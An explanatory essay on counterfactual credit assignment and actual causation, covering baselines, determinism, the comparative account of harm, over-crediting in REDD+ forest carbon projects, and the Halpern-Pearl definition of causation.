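# Counterfactual Credit Assignment: Attributing Outcomes to Agents in a Deterministic Physical World

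## What it means to credit an agent with an outcome

When people credit an agent with an outcome, they treat the outcome as wholly or partly that agent's doing, as when they say that a surgeon saved a patient or a manager lost a contract. Counterfactual credit assignment is a method for checking and measuring such claims. It compares what happened with what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, and attributes the difference to the agent. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an online essay on how learners turn feedback into better performance, lists many settings that need some method of this kind, including decisions about pay, civil and criminal law, elections decided on a politician's record, and everyday praise and blame.

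Much of the method is bookkeeping, some of it hard, but the method also raises a philosophical problem. To say what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, we have to suppose a different act. If earlier physical events and the laws of nature determined the agent's act, it is not obvious what that supposition means.

### Credit as a difference

*Counterfactual credit* is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened under a stated baseline:

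credit = V(what happened) − V(baseline)

V is whatever measure of value suits the case (money, lives saved, votes), and the *baseline* is the alternative we compare with the agent's actual conduct.

Suppose Rosa, a night guard at a warehouse holding £100,000 of stock, finds a burst pipe and closes the main valve. This keeps the stock dry but also puts out the boiler, which costs the firm £1,000 to restart. If she had left the valve open, the water would have ruined £40,000 of stock. With "leaves the valve open" as the baseline, her credit is £99,000 − £60,000 = £39,000.

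Because of the subtraction, Rosa gets no credit for the £60,000 of stock that would have survived without her. The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose closing a smaller valve next to the pipe would have stopped the water at a cost of only £200. Against that baseline, her credit is £99,000 − £99,800 = −£800. Both figures are correct because they use different baselines. A claim of credit is incomplete unless it states its baseline, and people can reasonably want different ones (doing nothing, the usual practice, the best act available).

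### What people want the number for

One use of credit is to guide the next choice. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Counterfactual reasoning* recommends ranking actions by how good each one is relative to the alternatives. It adds, as a rule of thumb, that doing a job yourself may achieve less than it appears to if someone else would have done it anyway. *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment as the problem of using feedback on a task to improve a strategy made of interacting pieces. Assigning credit for this purpose is worthwhile even if nobody deserves anything. For example, if Rosa's firm learns that guards who walk the floor save stock, it can schedule more walking.

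People can also use credit to decide how to divide a reward or a cost, as when a firm splits a bonus or a court divides liability for damage. In these cases the shares should add up to the total, a requirement that does not arise when people use credit to guide choices.

*Desert* means being owed praise, blame, reward or punishment for what one did, whether or not giving it does any good. A firm might pay Rosa a bonus purely to encourage the other guards. That would be a sensible policy, but it wouldn't settle whether she deserved the money.

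One number may not be enough for all of these, as a case of Derek Parfit's shows. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, presents it as a test of moral arithmetic. Floodwater threatens a hundred trapped miners, and four people can raise them in a lift by standing on a platform. On what Parfit called the share-of-the-total view, each of the four produces a quarter of the benefit, or 25 lives. Suppose that a fifth person is ready to take any of the four places, and that one of the four could go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. If she compares her share of 25 with the ten, she stays on the platform, and a hundred people live. If she leaves, a hundred and ten people live, because the fifth person takes her place and the miners are saved without her.

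Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected the share-of-the-total view for this kind of reason and argued that we should judge an act by the difference it makes relative to the alternatives. That seems plainly right as advice to the rescuer, but the figure of 25 may still be useful for other purposes. If someone later offers a reward for saving the hundred miners, splitting it equally among the four who stood on the platform seems fair enough, even though each of them was replaceable.

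Desert can differ from both. If Rosa had never heard the water and had closed the valve by stumbling against its lever in the dark, the stock would be just as dry and her counterfactual credit would still be £39,000, but few people would think anyone owed her thanks.

### Before the outcome and after it

So far the example has assumed that everybody knows what the water would have done. Rosa, standing at the valve, does not. Say that the warehouse floor has a drain. If the drain is clear, the water runs off harmlessly and the stock is safe whatever she does. If it is blocked, the water spreads and ruins the £40,000 worth. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is blocked. The credit she can expect from closing the valve, again compared with leaving it open, is

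£99,000 − (0.3 × £60,000 + 0.7 × £100,000) = £99,000 − £88,000 = £11,000.

In the morning someone inspects the drain. If it was blocked, the credit for what she did is £39,000, as before. If it was clear, the credit is £99,000 − £100,000 = −£1,000, because she put out the boiler unnecessarily. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is again £11,000. So credit computed beforehand and credit computed afterwards are equal on average, provided her probabilities were good, but they can differ widely on any particular night.

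Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone who is still choosing has only the first. A firm that judged its guards by the second alone would mark Rosa down on seven such nights out of ten for doing the sensible thing. *The Credit Assignment Problem* makes a similar point about companies, that a general downturn can hurt sales without being evidence about the quality of the strategy, and that a company that understands its own business reasonably well will sometimes be right to ignore the bad result. For compensation, the second figure usually matters more, because the point is to make good a loss that somebody suffered.

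According to the EA Forum entry, however, substantial doubt about what would have happened often remains even after the act, since nobody observes the alternative. In Rosa's case, there is at least a drain to inspect. There may be nothing comparable to inspect when asking how a company would have fared under a different chief executive, in which case the baseline term will always be an estimate.

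### Causal models and the but-for test

To work out a baseline, one needs a disciplined way of changing the act while leaving alone whatever ought to stay the same. The standard tool is a *causal model*: a set of variables, with equations that say how each depends on others. For the warehouse, let H be 1 if Rosa hears the water and 0 if she does not. Let D be 1 if the drain is blocked, C be 1 if she closes the valve, and F be 1 if the water reaches the stock. Two equations are enough:

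C = H  
F = D × (1 − C)

In words, Rosa closes the valve if she hears the water, and the water reaches the stock only if the drain is blocked and the valve is open. The values of H and D come from outside the model, so these variables have no equations and are called *exogenous*. The equations supply the values of C and F, which are called *endogenous*. A *context* assigns a value to every exogenous variable. In the context H = 1, D = 1, the equations give C = 1 and then F = 0, which is what happened. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) sets out the general version and considers only models without feedback loops, in which each context has exactly one solution. Everything the model leaves out, such as the burst pipe, stays at whatever value makes the equations true.

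An *intervention* sets one variable in the model to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To suppose that Rosa left the valve open, we replace C = H with C = 0 and solve again. Halpern writes the altered version of a model M as M with the subscript C ← 0. In the altered model, H is still 1, the drain is still blocked, and F is 1.

An intervention changes only the effects of the variable it sets, not its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill whose knob is set to high. If we intervene to set the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level does not change. We can't infer that if the flame had been low, someone must have turned the knob down. The Encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention is a causal process that comes from outside the system under study and need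 not involve human action.

This lets us calculate the second term of the credit formula. The value of the night is V = £100,000 − £1,000 × C − £40,000 × F. Credit is V in the original model minus V in the altered one, or £99,000 − £60,000 = £39,000.

The same machinery gives an exact form to the oldest test for whether an act was a cause at all. By the *but-for test*, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the act. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, a 2020 decision on employment discrimination, this is a matter of changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Halpern puts it formally. X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ, in a given model and context, if

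1. X = x and φ both hold there, and
2. there is some other value x′ such that [X ← x′] ¬φ holds there, meaning that after an intervention that sets X to x′, φ is false.

In Rosa's case, when the drain is blocked, C = 1 and F = 0 both hold, and so does [C ← 0] F = 1, so closing the valve was a but-for cause of the stock staying dry. When the drain is clear, setting C to 0 leaves F at 0, so closing the valve was not a but-for cause. Philosophers call this a question of *actual* causation because it concerns one valve on one night, unlike general claims such as "closing valves prevents floods".

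An outcome can have many but-for causes. The example in *Bostock* is a car accident that happened both because the defendant ran a red light and because of the plaintiff's own conduct. Similarly, if H were 0, so that Rosa never heard the water, the stock would get wet. Her hearing the water is therefore a but-for cause of the stock staying dry, just as her closing the valve is.

The test also gives wrong answers when a backup cause stands ready to produce the same outcome. Halpern and Judea Pearl built a more elaborate definition to handle such cases. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes it as perhaps the most prominent definition of actual causation at present, though Halpern is an author of both. Any verdict also depends on the model. If the warehouse model leaves out the drain, so that the second equation reads F = 1 − C, Rosa's act passes the test every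 time she hears water. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can give different answers about whether one event caused another. They consider this a feature because the argument then turns to which model better represents the world. That seems fair, but it means that a precise-looking credit figure is only as good as the equations behind it.

### The puzzle about determinism

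The first equation in the warehouse model makes Rosa's act a consequence of something earlier. *Determinism* is the thesis that this holds for everything, because the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix every later state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* shows how strong this thesis is with the example of Ted, who gets up during a televised football game to fetch a beer. The game and his thirst seem like good reasons for going to the fridge. Under determinism, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature also entail that he goes, which is a much stronger claim.

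Determinism does not imply fatalism, the view that some events will happen no matter what anyone does. If the stock had been fated to stay dry, it would have stayed dry even with the valve open, and Rosa's closing the valve would have achieved nothing. Under determinism, whether the stock stays dry can depend on her closing the valve, even though her closing it depended in turn on earlier things. Determinism does not imply predictability either. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones, can follow deterministic laws and still be impossible to predict for any forecaster who lives inside the world and has finite computing power.

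Determinism is often paired with *physical reduction*, the thesis that agents and their choices consist entirely of physical processes. On this view, Rosa's decision is a pattern of activity in her nervous system that follows the same laws as the water in the pipe. Either thesis could be true without the other, since a wholly physical world could contain chance and immaterial minds could follow strict laws. If both are true, no part of Rosa is outside the chain of physical causes.

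Suppose that the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together determined that Rosa would close the valve. To credit her with £39,000, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if she had left it open. But given that past and those laws, she could not have left it open, so this baseline seems impossible. If the comparison is still legitimate, we can also apply it to the causes of her act, such as her hearing the water, her training, and the state of her brain a minute earlier. The £39,000 seems as attributable to these causes as to Rosa, so it is unclear why the credit should stop with her.

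The warehouse model shows the difficulty on a small scale. Given H = 1, the equation C = H allows only one value for C, and the baseline came from deleting that equation. Anyone can do that on paper, but if the equation represents the working of natural law, it is less clear what the deletion corresponds to in the world. In the abstract of *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (2024) on PhilArchive, Calum McNamara explains that the standard theory of counterfactuals leaves two options when the laws are deterministic: if anything in the present had been different, including a person's choice, then either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different too. Rosa could not ordinarily claim to bring about either.

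Quantum mechanics does not settle the worry about human action. On the familiar account, even the fullest description of a radium atom gives only a probability that it will decay in a given period, so determinism is false. But according to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the theory's basic equation is normally taken to be deterministic, and chance enters only on interpretations that add a random "collapse" when someone makes a measurement. Whether determinism is true remains an open question. Suppose the chance is real, and Rosa's closing the valve depended on the decay of a single atom in her brain. The past would no longer have fixed her act, but it is hard to see how she would have gained any control over it, since she had no more say over the atom than over the year 1900. Chance might also be real without ever affecting her. The entry describes a world in which particles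 appear from nowhere, once every thousand years in an enormous volume of space, and everything else follows strict laws. Determinism is false in that world, but the worry about human action is unchanged.

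## Choosing what to compare the outcome with

We have to choose one of several possible baselines before we can calculate an agent's credit, whether or not the past determined what the agent did.

### One surgeon, seven baselines

A surgeon operates on ten patients with the same condition, and eight survive. Her usual replacement would have saved seven. Without an operation, two would have lived. The best available technique, which she did not use, would have saved nine. If we measure the outcome by the number of survivors, her credit is eight minus the number who would have survived under whichever of these baselines we choose.

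| Baseline | Survivors | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing (no operation) | 2 | 6 |
| Her absence (the replacement steps in) | 7 | 1 |
| What her replacement would have done | 7 | 1 |
| Her next-best act (the best of her other options) | 9 | −1 |
| Her usual conduct | depends on her record | unknown |
| What duty required | 7 or 9, depending on the duty | 1 or −1 |
| The state of things beforehand | 10 | −2 |

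The six extra survivors in the first row show the effect of surgery on these patients, so a health service deciding whether to fund the operation would want that figure. It is a much weaker measure of the surgeon's own contribution, because by the same comparison there would have been five extra survivors with her replacement.

Comparing a doctor's results with what would happen in her absence is different from comparing them with leaving her patients untreated, because hospitals find cover. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a passage quoted in the online essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, advises people who want to do good to compare their results with "what would have happened anyway". The essay also repeats Benjamin Todd's example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The victim comes round but has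 permanent spinal damage. The bystander's help was better than no help, but the victim would have done better without him because the paramedics were better trained. Someone choosing a job, or an employer deciding whom to keep on, should usually compare with what would happen in the person's absence.

The surgeon's credit is the same against absence and against replacement only if covering for her causes no harm elsewhere. Suppose her replacement comes from another ward, where he would have saved two people who now die. Ten people survive across the two wards if she works, and seven if she doesn't. Her credit against her own absence is then 3, although he would have saved only one fewer of her patients than she did. So it can be a mistake to dismiss a job because someone else would have done it. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, seems to have decided that it had overstated the importance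 of replaceability. The EA Forum's reading list on the subject includes a 2015 article by Todd headed "'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)".

The absence baseline also gives odd results when several agents are one another's backups. The essay's example is the AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna vaccines against Covid-19. Each seems to have made little difference given the other two, but the three together were valuable. Dividing that joint value among them is a separate problem.

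Credit against the next-best act is positive only if the agent picked her best option, so the surgeon's −1 means that she could have done better. This makes it useful for learning from a decision. While she is still choosing, though, any fixed baseline will do, because the technique that saves nine ranks first whether she subtracts 2, 7 or 9 from every option.

We can also compare the outcome with the surgeon's usual record. If she normally saves six out of ten such patients, saving eight is an improvement of two. An employer paying for improvement would use this measure, but it is a poor way to compare people, because a surgeon who normally saves nine would get −1 for the same morning's work. It also gives anyone who expects a bonus for improvement a reason to perform worse at first. Some learning algorithms make a similar comparison by subtracting an estimate of the usual reward.

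Judgments about compensation and blame usually require the duty baseline. If the surgeon owed her patients ordinary competence, and her replacement is an ordinarily competent surgeon, she saved one more patient than she had to. If the hospital's rules required the best technique, she saved one fewer than she should have. We can't tell from the survival figures which duty she had. Such norms also affect which comparison people make without being prompted.

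The last row looks absurd because it compares the outcome with the state of things that morning, when all ten patients were alive. Eight were alive afterwards, so the surgeon is counted as having lost two. The patients were already getting worse, and this baseline attributes that decline to her. It works when nothing would have changed without the agent, as when somebody steals a bicycle from a locked shed, and it then has the considerable advantage of being something people could observe.

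### "Rather than" what?

Some philosophers build the comparison into causation itself. On the usual view causation relates two things, a cause and an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes three alternatives. Work inspired by Bas van Fraassen adds a contrast on the side of the effect (c caused e rather than e\*), and work based on Christopher Hitchcock's adds one on the side of the cause (c rather than c\* caused e). Jonathan Schaffer, in 2005, defended a version with both. On his view "c caused e" is short for

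c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*,

and the context of the conversation supplies the parts that the speaker leaves out.

The surgeon's operating as she did, rather than not operating, caused eight patients rather than two to survive. It is also true that her operating as she did, rather than with the best technique, caused eight rather than nine to survive. Someone who praises her and someone who complains about her may therefore agree on every fact but have different contrasts in mind. Here c\* is the baseline, and counterfactual credit measures how much better e is than e\*.

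It matters that c\* is specific. *Causation and contrast classes* develops a version in which the contrast can be a class of alternatives, and concludes that causation is then well defined only if all members of the class, or none of them, stand in the right relation to the alternative effects. "Operating as she did rather than in some other way" fails this condition if the contrasting effect is that fewer than eight survive, because handing over to the replacement would have had that effect and using the best technique would not. The causal question therefore has no single answer until someone specifies the alternative.

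Stating the contrast explicitly does not settle which alternatives matter. If a gardener naps rather than watering the plants and they die, it seems right to say that his napping rather than watering them caused their death. But the plants would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, and it sounds wrong to say that her attending to royal business rather than watering them caused their death. Schaffer separates the truth of a causal claim, which depends on what would have happened, from whether the claim is appropriate in the context. He can therefore treat the claim about the Queen as true but inappropriate, because nobody was considering her as someone who might water the plants. This answer is reasonable, but it means that the theory of causation does not choose the baseline. Something else has to explain why the gardener's alternative matters and the Queen's does not, and the obvious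 candidate is his duty to water the plants.

### Harm and the golf clubs

The *counterfactual comparative account* of harm applies one of these baselines to a single person's well-being. *Doing Harm* formulates it as the claim that an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred. *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Pitcovski and Peet, 2022) adds that the size of the harm is the difference between how well off the person is and how well off they would have been without the event. Harm is then negative credit, measured against a baseline in which the event doesn't occur. The account is popular partly because it covers harm by deprivation. For example, death can be bad for someone even if being dead involves no suffering, because they would otherwise have had more good life.

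In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley described a case that still troubles the account's defenders. Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people think Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. The difference matters because many moral principles treat harming people as worse than not helping them.

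A defender might reply that keeping the clubs is an omission, and omissions are not events. This reply is much less attractive in Duncan Purves's version, where Batman takes a few test swings, likes the feel of the clubs and puts them away in his garage. The swings are events, and without them Robin would have had his present.

Another reply is to separate whether the event was bad for Robin from whether Batman harmed him. We might use the comparison to answer the first question and leave the second to a theory of what it is to do something to somebody. I think this is right about the golf clubs, but it gives up a lot, because people wanted an account of harm largely to determine when one person harms another.

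The published defences are still disputed. Hanna (2016), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, defended the account and thought earlier replies were on the right track but not fully adequate. De Villiers-Botha, in *Harm*, argued that Hanna's defence fails too, and that the omission problem has the same source as the account's trouble with preemption, where a backup would have done the damage anyway. Klocksiem, in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), offered a new defence, to which *Doing Harm* raises three sets of problems. Bradley concluded that moral theorists would do best to stop appealing to harm at all.

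Another option is to change the baseline. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a causal account of harming with a historical baseline, which is how things stood before the event. Robin is no worse off than he was before Batman went shopping, so by a plain before-and-after comparison he was not harmed. But if a factory's lead pollution stops a young child from ever learning to read, the factory has surely harmed her, even though she reads no worse than before.

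The duty baseline gives the right answer in both cases, because Batman owed Robin nothing and the factory owed the child clean air. If Robin had paid for the clubs, the baseline would correctly count Batman as harming him by keeping them. But it risks being circular. Philosophers often want to say that Batman must not do something *because* it would harm Robin, and they cannot explain the duty that way if they need the duty to identify the harm.

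Even "had the event not occurred" may not pick out one alternative. Pitcovski and Peet imagine Ruth, who is driving through the woods and plans to toss a coin at the next junction to decide which way to turn. If she turns right, she will very likely find treasure, and if she turns left, a gang will very likely kidnap and enslave her. She dies before reaching the junction. Suppose the rest of her life would be worth 5 if she found the treasure and −5 if the gang took her. There is no fact about how the coin would have landed, so her death is somewhere between a loss of 5 and a gain of 5. This holds even in a deterministic world, because something earlier would have had to be slightly different for her to survive, and the result of the toss depends on what that difference is.

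Pitcovski and Peet find that much tolerable. They worry more about physical chance, which adds a tiny probability of some freak disaster to almost every alternative, so that almost no event would be definitely harmful or definitely beneficial. Ignoring the freak alternatives causes problems when what actually happened was also a freak event. The obvious practical answer is a probability-weighted average, like the one for Rosa's blocked drain. It makes Ruth's death neutral if the coin was fair and gives freak disasters almost no weight. An insurer could use that average, but it measures expected harm, and someone who asks whether Ruth's death harmed her may want to know more than that.

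### Forest credits

In all these cases the baseline stayed fixed while people argued about it. A different problem arises when the party receiving credit can change the baseline. Under REDD+ (a scheme for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), projects protect tropical forest and sell carbon credits, each of which stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The number of credits depends on deforestation under the baseline minus actual deforestation in the project's forest. If a project loses 100 hectares and its baseline is 300, it gets credit for saving 200. Raising the baseline to 500 doubles that credit, even though the same amount of forest is left standing.

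Developers of the first generation of projects had a lot of influence over that number. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that they could choose among several certification methods. Each method projected future deforestation from past deforestation in a chosen reference area. Developers and certifying bodies both stood to earn more if the projects produced more credits.

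West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, checked these forecasts against forest that no project was protecting. The final version, in *Science*, covered 26 project sites in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. For each site, the researchers took circles of land elsewhere in the same country and kept those that had faced similar pressure, judged by earlier deforestation within 10 km of the project. They then weighted a few of these to form a *synthetic control*, a composite whose deforestation matched the site's before the project started. The composite's deforestation after that date was the new baseline.

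According to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*, only eight of the 26 sites showed any evidence of reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects that had published enough information to compare credits, the projects' own forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the new baselines supported only 5.4 million, or 6.1%. Some developers may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits, but West and colleagues did not attribute the whole gap to cheating. Developers may also have extrapolated honestly from alarming trends, and the rules tended to fix a baseline for ten years even if the pressures on the forest changed.

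Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), the certifier's reply, begins with the fair point that a synthetic control is also an estimate. Verra saw no reason to prefer a control built from one to nine circles, often hundreds of kilometres away, to a reference region selected with local knowledge.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, gave more detailed objections. (One of them sat on a Verra advisory group, and several worked for the company Space Intelligence.) For one dense rainforest project in Congo, three of the four control areas lay in savanna woodland. The whole project area was under a logging concession that the project aimed to keep inactive, but none of the control areas was under one. Mitchard and colleagues also applied two stricter tests of whether the controls had tracked the project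 sites before the projects began, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. Removing one filter from the selection of controls reversed the result for seven sites. One Colombian site went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

They also argued that the satellite data hid real successes. Let R_d be the share of true deforestation that the data detect, and R_f the share of intact forest that they wrongly mark as cleared. For a site of area A with true deforestation D, the measured figure is

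R_f(A − D) + R_d D.

Subtracting this figure for a project from the figure for a control of the same size gives the true difference multiplied by (R_d − R_f). Estimates for drier parts of Africa put the two rates at 0.19 and 0.08, so a saving of 100 hectares would show up as only 11. In the wet tropics it would show up as about 83. This is a serious problem for the African results in particular. But if the error rates are the same in the project and its control, as the derivation assumes, the errors shrink the difference without making a successful project look worse than its control. Mitchard and colleagues also found calculation errors, and correcting them raised the 6.1% to 9.8%.

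These objections cast doubt on individual results from 2023, but later work with other methods also found that projects had received too many credits. According to a summary by the German research centre iDiv, a 2025 study in *Science* by Tang and colleagues again used synthetic controls, this time to assess 52 projects. About a third of the project units had significantly less deforestation than expected, and the evidence supported only 13.2% of the tradable credits.

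Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations of 44 projects in April 2026. Thirty-six of the projects had reduced deforestation, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. In total, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported (95% interval 5.4 to 26.5). Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio was about 4. West is a co-author and his group produced two of the six evaluations, so this is not a fully independent check on the 2023 study.

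They also tested the complaint about satellites. A European Union dataset detected more deforestation inside the projects than the projects' own maps did, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. West and colleagues used a different dataset in 2023, so this result doesn't show that theirs was reliable, but evaluations that used the European data also found over-crediting. For the 17 projects that had mapped their reference areas, those areas were easier to reach and less forested than the projects, which would make them easier to clear. Swinfield and colleagues attributed much of the excess credit to this choice of area and even more to the forward projections, though with considerable uncertainty about the shares.

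Developers might still argue that they put projects where they knew of local threats that no outside dataset records. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. The 23 projects with comparable claims had together claimed 3.9 times the avoided deforestation that the researchers estimated. The strongest factor they could measure was accessibility, meaning travel time to the nearest town. A hidden factor just as strong would still leave 13 of the 23 projects claiming too much, and one three times as strong would leave six. Local knowledge could therefore explain the excess claims of some projects, but probably not most of the overall gap.

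### Signs of a bad baseline

A baseline is most clearly suspect when the party receiving the credit can game it. Having someone else make the forecast helps but may not be enough. West and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately degrade a control area to make the project beside it look good. Newer rules use a whole jurisdiction's average deforestation over five or six years as the baseline, and leave the analysis to data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits. Swinfield and colleagues note that a jurisdiction could still join just when it expects deforestation to fall, or that the prospect of joining could set off a burst of clearing first. They would prefer to issue credits only after the outcome is known, by comparing it with measured controls.

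An unstated baseline is another bad sign, and a common one. "She saved eight patients" could correspond to a credit of 6, 1 or −1, depending on the baseline.

The baseline may also differ between the agents being compared. Suppose a second surgeon saves nine out of ten similar patients. If a hospital compares her with the usual replacement but compares the first surgeon with no operation, she gets a credit of 2 and the first surgeon gets 6, although the second did better. The hospital should apply the same rule to both, though the number it subtracts may differ. If the second surgeon's patients had been milder cases and eight would have recovered untreated, comparing both surgeons with no operation would fairly give her a credit of 1 and the first surgeon 6.

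## Testing whether an agent was a cause when a backup was ready

The but-for test can clear an agent who plainly did the thing, if something else would have produced the same outcome.

This happens in two ways. In *overdetermination*, two or more causes operate at once and each would have been enough alone. Suppose Ann and Bob carelessly start separate fires that reach a house together, and either fire alone would have burned it down. Neither fire passes the but-for test, because the house would still have burned without it, so the test seems to imply that nobody burned down the house.

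In *preemption*, one cause brings the outcome about and thereby stops a backup that would have done so. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the test as well. (The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's cases about moral responsibility, in which a hidden device would have forced a choice that the agent makes unaided, have the same structure.)

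If a shattering that happens slightly later is a different event, too many things count as causes. Suzy would be a cause, because without her the bottle would have broken slightly later. But a breeze that slowed her rock by a hundredth of a second would also be a cause, as would nearly everything else in the vicinity.

Counterfactual credit has the same limitation. If the bottle was worth £5 and the baseline is that Suzy doesn't throw, her throw cost the bottle's owner nothing. That is the right figure for a parent deciding whether to stop Suzy and leave Billy alone, but it doesn't show whose rock broke the bottle.

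### Holding Billy's miss fixed

Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, and let BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. A model with the single equation BS = ST or BT treats the children as interchangeable, so no definition could use it to tell them apart. The model needs to include the reason we pick out Suzy, which is that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. Halpern therefore uses two more variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle":

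SH = ST  
BH = BT and not SH  
BS = SH or BH

Both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

The 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, usually known as the modified definition, has three conditions. X = x is an *actual cause* of an outcome φ, in a given model and context, if

1. X = x and φ both hold there,
2. there is a set W of other variables and some other value x′ such that φ is false after an intervention that sets X to x′ and holds everything in W at its actual value w, or in symbols [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, and
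3. no smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

X can be one variable or several. When W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test, so an act that passes the but-for test is still a cause. Condition 3 keeps unnecessary variables out of X. Without it, Suzy's throwing and sneezing would together count as a cause of the shattering.

These are the interventions that matter for the bottle:

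| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails because Billy's rock now hits. In the third row we hold BH at 0, the value it actually had, and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The pair of throws is not a cause either, because Suzy's throw alone satisfies condition 2.

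Earlier versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, identified Suzy's throw as a cause by supposing that Billy had not thrown. Supposing instead that Suzy had not thrown would make Billy's throw a cause too, so these versions needed an extra clause to rule it out. That clause was hard to get right, and Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 version. In their example, a prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires another gun. A loads, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading is a cause of the death because we may suppose that B had fired and C had not. Under the modified definition, we may hold variables only at the values they actually had, so B still does not fire and A's loading makes no difference.

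The third row of the table is still odd, because Suzy does not throw and Billy throws with perfect aim but misses for no reason. Chockler and Halpern concede in *Responsibility and Blame* that this may be an unreasonable situation to consider. One can defend it as a way to isolate the route by which Suzy's throw had its effect, without claiming that events could have happened that way.

The same method gives a bad result in a case Halpern takes from Christopher Hitchcock. Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin, who wants to make Bodyguard look good, adds poison only because the antidote is there, and Victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, Victim dies. So the antidote counts as a cause of Victim's survival, although it only cancelled a danger it had brought about. To fix this, Halpern ranks worlds by how normal they are and disregards any test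 world less normal than the actual one. This excludes the world where Assassin poisons the coffee without the antidote, because that contradicts the story. The exclusion is reasonable for the coffee, but it is hard to see why a world with Billy's unexplained miss should count as normal enough to keep.

### Two fires and a polluted river

For the fires, let AF be 1 if Ann's fire reaches the house, BF be 1 if Bob's fire does, and HB be 1 if the house burns, so that HB = AF or BF. If we remove Ann's fire, Bob's still burns the house, and there is no other variable to hold fixed. If we remove both fires, the house does not burn. Under the modified definition, the pair of fires is therefore the cause, and each fire is only *part of a cause*.

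This verdict may seem unacceptable, since most of us would say that Ann's fire and Bob's fire each caused the damage. Halpern answers that what we ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his definition. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each fire was a cause whether either was enough to burn the house or both were needed. The modified definition distinguishes these cases. When both fires are needed, each is a but-for cause and so counts as a cause, but when either is enough, each is only part of a cause. That seems a reasonable tradeoff as long as anyone who uses the definition to assign liability also counts parts of causes, because a court that asked only whether each fire was a cause by itself would have to excuse both Ann and Bob.

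A more serious worry is that the verdict changes with the variables. Suppose we add three variables for how the house burned: by Ann's fire only, by Bob's only, or by both together. The first two are actually 0. If we hold them there and remove Ann's fire, the house survives, so Ann's fire is now a cause in its own right, and so is Bob's. Suppose instead that we add only K, for "Bob's fire burns the house without Ann's":

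K = BF and not AF  
HB = AF or K

Now Ann's fire is a cause and Bob's is not even part of one. These equations are the same as the ones for the bottle, with different variable names, so we have turned overdetermination into preemption by adding a variable.

Halpern accepts both results and thinks they are a merit of the definition, because someone who adds only K has shown interest only in Ann's fire. But the lopsided equation for the rocks reflected the physical fact that Suzy's rock arrived first. The two fires arrive together, so no such fact supports a lopsided equation for them, and Ann could fairly object to the model.

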